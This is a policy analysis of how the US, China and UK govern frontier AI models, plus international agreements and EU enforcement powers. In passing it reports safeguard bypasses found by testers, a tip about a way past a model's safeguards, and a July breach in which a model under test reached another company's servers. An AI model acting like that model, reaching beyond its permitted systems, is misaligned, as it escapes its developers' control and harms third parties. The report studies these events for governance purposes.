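Officials receive incident reports after harm or danger has appeared, but national governments can sometimes act before a model is released. The US federal government, China and the United Kingdom have no general statute on frontier models. Their powers come from trade law, internet regulation and agreements with companies. A comparison of AI statutes would miss most of these powers, so it is more useful to ask what triggers each one, who decides, whether a company can refuse and what the public learns.

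| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Can a company refuse? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review before release | Secret test of hacking ability | Director of the National Security Agency | Yes | Very little |
| US testing agreements | The developer's consent | Testing center in the Commerce Department, with the developer | Yes | Nothing recent; the center stopped publishing |
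| US export controls | Risk that a foreign military or spy agency benefits | Secretary of Commerce | No, but it can sue | What leaks or the company discloses |
| China's filing and assessment | A public service that could sway opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | No | A list of approved services |
| China's draft export controls | Transfer abroad of a listed technology | Ministry of Commerce | No | The list |
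| UK testing | The developer's consent | AI Security Institute, with the developer | Yes | Some test results |

### The June 2026 order and federal testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It tells agencies to build a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. Developers can also help choose those partners.

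The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order's definition. The framework officials wrote to carry out the order may be broader. On August 4, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The framework excludes open models, whose release nobody can reverse.

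The White House has not published the framework. An official told Axios that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) reports that companies at an early-August meeting could read the final version but could not scan or photograph it. One source summarized the framework's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry didn't know which models or partners the framework covered. A small laboratory that was not at the meeting can't work out for itself whether its model qualifies, though it can ask the government.

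It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to fail them, but that doesn't justify hiding the general definition or the rules for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearance check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra check would take time, but these centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for funding.

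A separate set of voluntary agreements covers a wider range of dangers. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST (2026) explains that developers often provide the center with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do rather than how often they refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

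The center has since become less stable. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the rental price used earlier, the computing for one training run of 10^26 operations would cost eleven times the center's annual budget.

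### The export-control directive on Anthropic

Ten days after the order, the government also used its power to compel a company. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter required a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access Mythos or Fable. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so CSIS is slightly wrong to say that the letter blocked non-US citizens.

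Although the order on its face restricted exports, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On June 26 Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Commerce ended the license requirement for both models on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records. The episode had lasted 18 days. The withdrawal letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says a license is "no longer required". Commerce had first reviewed the security risks with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

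The June 2 order did not prevent any of this. It states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Commerce relied on its existing powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that implement it.

Commerce's legal case looks weak. One of the rules it cited concerns military and intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if doing so releases the technology itself. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights. Commerce had advised companies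 in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export, and a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce the power it seems to have assumed it already had.

The best argument for Commerce is that a foreign laboratory could use access to a model to distill it, acquiring some of the technology without copying any weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with an analogy to software, where the regulations exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the challenged directive a week later but did not give up the theory behind it.

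The directive also makes the rest of the system less voluntary. On June 26, while the Anthropic controls were still in place, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. The June order allowed the developer to refuse, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's products.

### Pre-emption and the bills in Congress

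Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. The president can't do this alone. The order of December 11, 2025, instead set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and prepared restrictions on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. It left state duties on frontier developers in place. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a statute overriding existing and future state AI laws.

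Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft also covered topics such as job training and international standards, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes. The sponsors then turned its frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill was sent to two House committees on July 23. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027.

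The FRONTIER Act would bring much of the state template into federal law. The text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and provides for licensed "independent verification organizations". Like Illinois, it would require audits. It would also allow emergency orders restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state has. According to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court. Congress would receive every order. Fines for violating an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

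Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, but the decision could be challenged in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run safety tests.

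How much power states would lose under the FRONTIER Act depends on its wording. The Act's summary describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" for developers concerning catastrophic frontier risk. If "new" means adopted after the federal law, California could keep SB 53 but could not add the loss-of-control reports in Assembly Bill 1. If it means anything beyond the federal duties, the ban could also block existing state rules. A temporary ban can also have lasting effects. If Congress had suspended state laws for three years from March 2027, Illinois's audit duty, due to start in January 2028, could not have taken effect until March 2030, and nobody would have learned by then whether such audits work.

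Supporters of pre-emption want companies to follow one set of rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte warns of a "patchwork of state regulations". Supporters also have a democratic argument, because a California law that changes how a company trains its models affects people in every other state, who had no vote on it. The federal government also has classified information that a state emergency office usually lacks.

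Opponents answer that states wrote the only binding US rules on frontier models. A weak federal law could replace them and stay unchanged for years. The patchwork is also less of a problem for frontier developers than for other AI companies, because the three state laws are so alike. CSIS suggests using the state laws as experiments that Congress can learn from.

The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the June draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. That seems right. Emergency powers that depend on secret intelligence fit better in federal law than in state law. There is much less reason to stop states from requiring companies to publish information or protect employees who report dangers. If Congress overrides those state requirements, the federal replacements should take effect the same day.

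### China's controls on content and capabilities

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the United States does, but mostly because of the content they might produce. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its local offices test the service and can delay its launch. The Interim Measures forbid content that endangers the state or undermines national unity, as well as discrimination and false information. China's technical security standard gives companies more detail on what the assessment should cover.

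These tests reveal little about how dangerous a model is. A public chatbot that writes poems needs a filing because it might produce prohibited content. The Interim Measures don't apply to a model that a company develops and uses internally without serving the Chinese public, even if it can break into a bank's computer systems. Some parts of the system could still help against dangerous capabilities. The regulator already examines services before launch and can order changes, so it would need new tests and expert staff but wouldn't have to create a pre-launch review.

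China's main document on dangerous capabilities is its AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee and the country's computer emergency response center published version 2.0 in September 2025. The framework recommends measures against weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and ordinary product failures. It has no legal force, so a developer would not break the law by ignoring its advice on loss of control.

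China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, is binding but vague about AI. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight, but it does not specifically require frontier developers to test for dangerous capabilities. The amendments also raised fines for the most serious security failures to as much as 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. These fines matter more to companies with poor security than to companies whose models could be used to attack others.

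China's newest proposal does address capabilities, through export controls. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would control putting restricted models on servers abroad, but would not control foreigners' use of them through a website, app or programming interface. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, though restricting exports of valuable technologies also protects China's commercial position. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed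 technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found in January 2025 that safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, resembled those Western developers had made in Seoul. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk management framework with "red lines" that models should not cross, on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Neither document shows what companies do in practice. Also in July, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI developers, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other four were DeepSeek, Zhipu, Meta and xAI. Chinese companies may test more than they publish,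 since their regulator sees material that the public doesn't.

### Testing without a statute in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before and after release, but it isn't a regulator. It depends on developers to give it access, and it can't make them fix what it finds or delay a launch. Developers have reasons to cooperate, because the institute has skilled staff, works with the government's cybersecurity experts and finds weaknesses for free. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that it found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. For two models released six months apart, the expert effort needed to do this rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours, which suggests that developers can make real progress with this kind of help.

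The arrangement is weak because a company can refuse access. If one did, the institute couldn't inspect its model before release, and the public might not learn of the refusal. A developer can also offer access so late that the institute has time for only a few tests.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament had not passed them by December 2026. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill in March 2025 to create an AI authority, but the government did not back it. A statute could give the institute a right to see models while leaving release decisions to someone else. That would fix the worst gap, though the institute might lose some of the informal trust that now gets it access to companies' staff and unreleased work.

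### A new cyberattack capability a week before release

Suppose a developer is a week away from releasing a closed model worldwide when its tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks on them. The developer wants to keep its launch date. The table compares what would happen if the developer were based in each of the three countries.

| Government | Could request | Could require | Could block |
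|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Early access, or release to trusted partners first | A license for foreign access, if its legal theory holds | Foreign access at once, and in practice perhaps all access |
| China | Changes or a delay, through informal contact | Assessment and filing for a public service | A public launch in China, and some transfers abroad |
| United Kingdom | Early access or a delay | No test of the model | Nothing under AI-specific powers |

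In the United States, a full 30-day review starting on Tuesday would end more than three weeks after the planned release. The government could finish sooner, but it couldn't make the developer wait. The state laws would require a transparency report but wouldn't delay the launch. If officials were alarmed enough, the Commerce Department could send another is-informed letter within hours. A developer that had prepared after the events of June might have a system ready to check users' nationality. It could then still release the model to Americans on Monday, so the letter would do little against an American criminal.

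In China, the developer would need to have completed the assessment and filing before offering the service to the public. The CAC could still step in after that, but the filing rules don't make hacking ability a specific ground for doing so. Officials would probably make their request by telephone, and the company would be unwise to refuse. Chinese law might also benefit the state in another way, because a 2021 rule makes companies report flaws in their own network products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. If the developer warned Chinese software makers about the flaws its model had found, the ministry would hear of many of them before anyone had repaired them. This could speed up national defense, or give the state's own hackers time to exploit the flaws.

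In Britain, the institute could test the model during the week and tell the developer how its skills compared with those of earlier models, but the developer could still release it. The Computer Misuse Act makes it an offense to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for hacking, and a prosecutor might try to apply this to a model. But the developer would argue that many defenders want the same tool, and a prosecution after release would come too late to prevent it.

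The UK's position is even worse if the developer is in California, because the British government can only make requests, while the US government can cut off British users. The wording of the June letter seems to have barred the UK institute's testers too, unless the Commerce Department licensed or exempted them. A country that relies on testing foreign models therefore needs the goodwill of foreign governments as much as that of the companies.

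An open-weight model would be harder for all three governments to control. The US framework doesn't cover such models, and American export rules exempt widely published software. China's filing rules cover services to the public, so posting weights on a foreign website may fall outside them. China's draft export controls could apply before publication, when a license requirement could still have some effect. None of the three governments could recover the weights once they were published.

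### Speed against legal certainty

The June directive shows the strengths of executive power. The government went from a warning to a worldwide shutdown faster than any legislature could have passed a law. It could also use information it would not want to discuss in public, such as which Russian or Chinese units were trying to use the models. If the danger was as serious as officials believed, a month of public consultation would have been unreasonable.

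But companies can't plan around a rule they first see in a letter addressed to a competitor. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control in a temporary category of its export list, once it knows which technical features concern it. Every developer could then check its own models. The letter's origin is another problem. According to public reports, a US company had told senior officials about a way past the models' safeguards. The tip may have been correct and well meant, but a secret process gives companies a reason to report their rivals and prevents outsiders from telling whether officials acted on evidence or on a grudge.

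Voluntary and informal powers also change with the people who hold them. The US testing center has had a new name and several leaders in 2026, and a future president could revoke the June order as easily as President Trump revoked President Biden's. British ministers could cut the institute's budget without Parliament repealing a law. China's leadership changes less often, but a Chinese company that disagrees with its regulator is unlikely to get an independent hearing.

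An emergency power like the FRONTIER Act's would keep most of the speed, because the government could act first and defend its decision afterward. It would also put the burden of proof on the government and give Congress a record of how officials use the power. In the example, though, the secretary would have to show a present or impending catastrophe from a model that nobody outside the company had yet used, and a court might reasonably find that a dangerous skill isn't enough. The bill would make this procedure the only federal way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But a secretary who expected to lose the hearing could still try export law and cite, as Commerce did in June, the risk of helping a foreign military intelligence service.

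## Comparing international agreements

A government can enforce its laws on AI developers abroad only if other governments cooperate. International agreements could fill that gap, but they have to be judged differently from statutes. A statute binds everyone in its territory and is enforced by courts and officials, while a treaty binds only the states that choose to join, and most treaties let them leave. Treaties also rarely bind companies directly, because each government first has to apply them through its own law. An agreement on frontier models can therefore fail because states refuse to join or later leave, or because a member state doesn't apply it at home.

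### Five tests for an agreement

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and three colleagues, proposes three measures of how law-like an agreement is. Obligation is whether the text legally binds the states. Precision is how exactly it defines what they have to do. Delegation is whether the states have let a third party, such as a court, interpret or enforce the rules or settle disputes.

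An agreement can score high on one measure, such as precision, and low on another, such as legal force. The Basel III banking accord, for example, sets a precise minimum for banks' common equity of 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, but it has no legal force until national regulators adopt it.

Comparing agreements on AI security also requires looking at membership and verification. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a treaty with 100 members could still cover almost none of them. Verification is the ability to check whether members keep their promises. It differs from delegation because an agreement may give a court the power to rule on breaches but provide no inspectors to find them.

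| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Third party | Membership | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on parties once in force | Low | Can recommend, not rule | 21 signatories, including the US but not China | States' own reports |
| G7 Hiroshima code | None | Low to medium | None | Any developer that takes part | Companies' own answers, published by the OECD |
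| Seoul commitments | None | Medium, with one dated task | None | 20 companies | Anyone can read the published frameworks |
| Network of testing institutes | None | Low | None | Mostly US allies | Joint tests, with no right of access |
| UN panel and dialogue | None | No rules to follow | The panel can only report | All UN members | None |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention is the only treaty in the table, and it is very probably not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The EU ratified on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it isn't a member state, so it doesn't count toward the three.

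The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows only one ratification in the 21 months to mid-June, when Albania became the 21st signatory. The convention takes effect just over three months after the fifth ratification. For it to apply in December 2026, four more signatories would have had to ratify by the end of August, a much faster pace than before. No EU country has signed separately from the EU, so the three Council of Europe members required must come from outside it. Candidates include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

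The Council of Europe (2024) treaty uses "shall" in nearly every article, but its obligations are imprecise. Article 12 comes closest to addressing security. It requires states to take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliable AI. These measures "could include" security requirements, but a government could arguably comply by publishing some guidance. Article 16 goes further and requires measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with testing before first use "where appropriate". A biological attack would violate human rights, but no article specifies which models governments should test for that danger. The convention, which the Council of Europe calls "essentially technology-neutral", has no rules specific to general-purpose models.

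The convention's exclusions leave out much of what matters for security. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it doesn't cover national defense at all. An intelligence service that stole a foreign company's model weights would probably claim the security exclusion. According to the EU's proposal to join, reproduced by EU Monitor, the AI Act also excludes national security, but only for systems used "exclusively" for that purpose.

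The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably still cover the July breach, because OpenAI's tests reached another company's servers and private data. Governments must also exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research. This duty has no deadline and is the closest the convention comes to incident reporting.

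Each party chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will rely on the AI Act, which it adopted before the convention opened for signature. By the counterfactual test used for environmental treaties, which compares outcomes with what would have happened without the treaty, the convention will therefore have almost no effect on a developer selling in Europe.

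No court enforces the convention. States settle disputes by negotiation, and a Conference of the Parties can recommend an interpretation. Each party reports on its own measures within two years of joining and must set up an independent domestic oversight body. A party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

The larger problem is membership. The United States signed the treaty in September 2024 but hasn't ratified it. If it did, a clause for federal countries would let it apply the obligations only to the federal government, not to the states. China took no part in the negotiations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that of the eleven negotiating states from outside the Council, none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

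### Voluntary codes, joint testing and scientific advice

The G7's Hiroshima code, from October 2023, is for developers of the most advanced AI systems. Its eleven actions include testing models, sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights against insiders as well as hackers. Each company decides how much of this is enough. In February 2025 the OECD, an economic organization of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework in which companies answer a common questionnaire. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them. Readers can still compare the answers and see, for example, that one company describes its insider controls in detail and another avoids the subject.

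National testing institutes formed a network after the Seoul summit of May 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members, which don't include China, compare methods and test models together. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model if one team gives it better tools or more time, so countries can't enforce a shared limit on dangerous capabilities until they agree on how to measure those capabilities. But the network has no right of access to any model, so it depends on what companies offer its members, and the American member has stopped publishing its research.

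In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes the evidence every year without prescribing policy. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can bind states, but both include countries outside the G7 and the testing network. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the panel's work, and their report doesn't recommend policies either.

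The summits have moved away from safety. CSIS points to their names, which changed from the AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026.

### From a promise in Seoul to statute

In the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies' main promise was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Three US states now have laws that require publishing such a framework.

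| Text | In effect | Duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Publish a framework by February 2025 | Bad publicity |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | Adopt a framework and give it to the AI Office; publish a summary where necessary | Loss of an easy way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
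| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same, with methods described "in detail" | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | Same as California, with a yearly audit | Civil penalty |

In Seoul, companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits. New York has dropped its similar ban, and none of the three statutes now contains that duty. The pledge therefore binds a company only if the company repeats it in its framework.

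CSIS attributes the overlap between Seoul and these laws to parallel development by many of the same people, not to Seoul causing the laws. It identifies President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 as the first influential text, and the state laws retain that order's threshold of 10^26 operations. Some of the civil society groups that worked on both the EU Code and the state bills also shared philanthropic funders.

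The dates mostly support CSIS. California's failed SB 1047, as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, would have required a written safety protocol. That was three months before the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks by the time they signed the summit's commitments. South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, passed its AI Framework Act seven months later without a duty to publish such a framework.

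But the Seoul promise probably changed how some companies behaved. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one during 2025, although this doesn't measure how well companies have kept the commitments. The promise also made the later laws easier to pass, since a company can hardly call a duty unworkable after agreeing to it in public. Most likely, a small group of people had the idea for the frameworks, the Seoul promise spread it to reluctant companies, and legislators then made it hard to abandon.

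Although the convention is legally binding, it has had less visible effect than this voluntary promise. The promise was for a specific document by a specific date, so anyone could see who had missed the deadline.

### Proposals for a global agreement

The Hugging Face breach and similar incidents revived interest in a wider agreement. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight during the UN General Assembly in September 2026, while the United States rejected regulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes an initiative by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories and EU support, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The two reports may well concern the same statement, so adding their totals could count some countries twice.

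The EU is pursuing global AI rules through several forums. The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026) reports that European Council President António Costa wants the UN to have a "central role". The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is also working through the G7 and G20. Uuk summarizes a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after the US midterm elections in November, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin that month and will return to the subject in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

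The election is of limited help to the EU because the president negotiates treaties and two thirds of the Senate must consent to them. Congress could instead pass matching rules as ordinary law, but President Trump could veto the bill. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen acknowledged that working with Congress would take time.

Canada has a more specific idea, a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That body monitors risks to the financial system and coordinates rules that its members apply at home. It isn't based on a treaty and can't fine anyone, so it relies mainly on peer review and reputational pressure. An AI version without a treaty could begin quickly because it wouldn't have to wait for national parliaments.

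Evan Solomon, the minister responsible, has discussed an AI safety organization with other governments (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On December 3 he called the need urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Carney also raised AI with President Xi Jinping in November. The Canadian account of the meeting promised more cooperation but named no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026).

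The financial model would work less well for AI because most governments can't demand a frontier developer's records. Bank regulators already have that power over banks, so they have information to compare when they meet their foreign counterparts. Members of an AI board who couldn't get internal records from OpenAI or DeepSeek could compare only what the companies chose to publish.

### What nuclear-style inspectors could check

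Some proposals go much further and borrow from nuclear governance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an AI equivalent of each. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules on frontier models. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The agency would grow out of the network of testing institutes and try out data center inspections only at a late stage.

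The comparison is based on frontier training's need for scarce, visible equipment. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. A country that wants the chips would have a strong reason to accept inspections.

Inspectors could count chips, confirm where they are and look for tampering. They could also check whether chips that a company reports as idle are actually idle. Belfield describes one method in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with a secret training run, though the auditor learns nothing about the work itself.

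Suppose a company reports 100,000 idle chips but is secretly training a model on 10,000 of them. If every busy chip answers late, an auditor who tests 30 at random will catch at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

A run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips takes months, which leaves time for several checks. An auditor can therefore detect large violations from small samples, as long as they know the data center exists.

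The check becomes much harder when chips are busy with legitimate work. Data centers spend much of their time answering customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, a model also generates huge numbers of answers, so from outside the training can look like ordinary service. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from such work after the initial training run, so the problem is growing.

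Nuclear inspectors weigh material and compare the total with the records, so they can detect a missing kilogram. A similar check would not detect stolen model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Even a trillion-parameter model's weights fit on a portable drive.

An AI treaty would also need regular amendments to its danger threshold, because the compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is stable because it depends on physics. Amending a treaty can be slow. Under the Council of Europe's convention, for example, an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it. Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites.

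The nuclear bargain is also hard to copy for AI. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still have power stations, which are separate from the weapons, but the same AI model can find security flaws for both defenders and attackers. China also makes its own AI chips, so it would have less reason than most countries to accept inspections in return for imported chips.

Inspectors of this kind would have missed the July breach. OpenAI was running a known type of test on its own equipment, and every chip could have been where the records listed it. A system designed to find secret training runs is of little help when a developer loses control of a model it was training openly.

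### Binding agreement or domestic law first

The case for a binding agreement is that AI security incidents can cause harm across borders, while most of the power to prevent them stops at the border. Hugging Face's intruders came from another company's laboratory, and the next victim could be a hospital in a country with no say over the developer. Virkkunen argues that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. A country that imposes strict rules alone also risks losing developers to countries with looser rules, and domestic law cannot restrain a foreign intelligence service.

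*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* summarizes the arguments of sceptics who think such an agreement is out of reach. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, argue that countries cannot coordinate while companies hold the data on what their models can do and rival powers refuse to bind themselves. They expect coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only through existing institutions. Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer, argues that no international text can constrain a US government that sees control over domestic AI as a strategic necessity. Leicht thinks other countries should focus on how people use the models.

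Another view is that much of the progress will come from voluntary practice. Companies would commit to a practice, testers would measure it consistently, and customers would come to expect it. Schwab and colleagues add that countries can fix many gaps in their own laws without waiting for a treaty on which capabilities to ban. They think countries without frontier developers can't write treaties that constrain the laboratories, but can build the testing and reporting systems that any treaty would need.

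A domestic law's effect abroad depends on what it regulates. A company can write a detailed risk report for Europe and a short one for everyone else at little extra cost, so European reporting requirements may not change what it does elsewhere. But few companies would train a safe model for Europe and a dangerous one for Brazil, so strict EU requirements for safeguards built into models could protect people in both places.

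The sceptics have the better argument on duties for developers. National laws already impose these duties or soon will, and a global treaty that both the United States and China would sign today would probably be as vague as the convention. Waiting for one would give companies a reason to delay.

Domestic law is a poor substitute for an international agreement when one government has information that another urgently needs. California, for example, can receive an incident report without telling the country where the victim is. The convention adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is a more modest model than the IAEA. It requires governments to notify other states of nuclear accidents that could affect them. It came into force a month after it was adopted, and both superpowers had signed it.

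An AI version could require governments to warn each other within, say, 72 hours of learning that a frontier model had broken into systems abroad or that someone had stolen its weights. It would need a shared definition of an incident, which doesn't exist yet, since the terms in California's law have no direct counterpart in the EU's. It would also need effective domestic reporting laws, because governments can't pass on incidents that developers don't report to them. It wouldn't need a compute treaty, inspectors or agreement on which models to ban.

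## Checking enforcement and compliance

The EU has much stronger formal enforcement powers than the US states. But by early December 2026, no authority appeared to have publicly fined a frontier developer under the EU AI Act or the state laws.

### Powers and maximum fines

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, through its AI Office, against any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. This applies wherever the company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

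| Power | What the Commission can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and anything else it needs to check compliance | The request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model or appoint independent experts to do it | For cases where documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or mitigation; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Only "where necessary and appropriate" |
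| Interim measures (Regulation 2026/1755) | Keep a model off the market before opening proceedings | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the company can respond first |

Under the regulation that the European Commission adopted in July, an evaluation can include access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and to everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company can't see which tests officials run. The same regulation contains the interim measures, which have been available since August 10.

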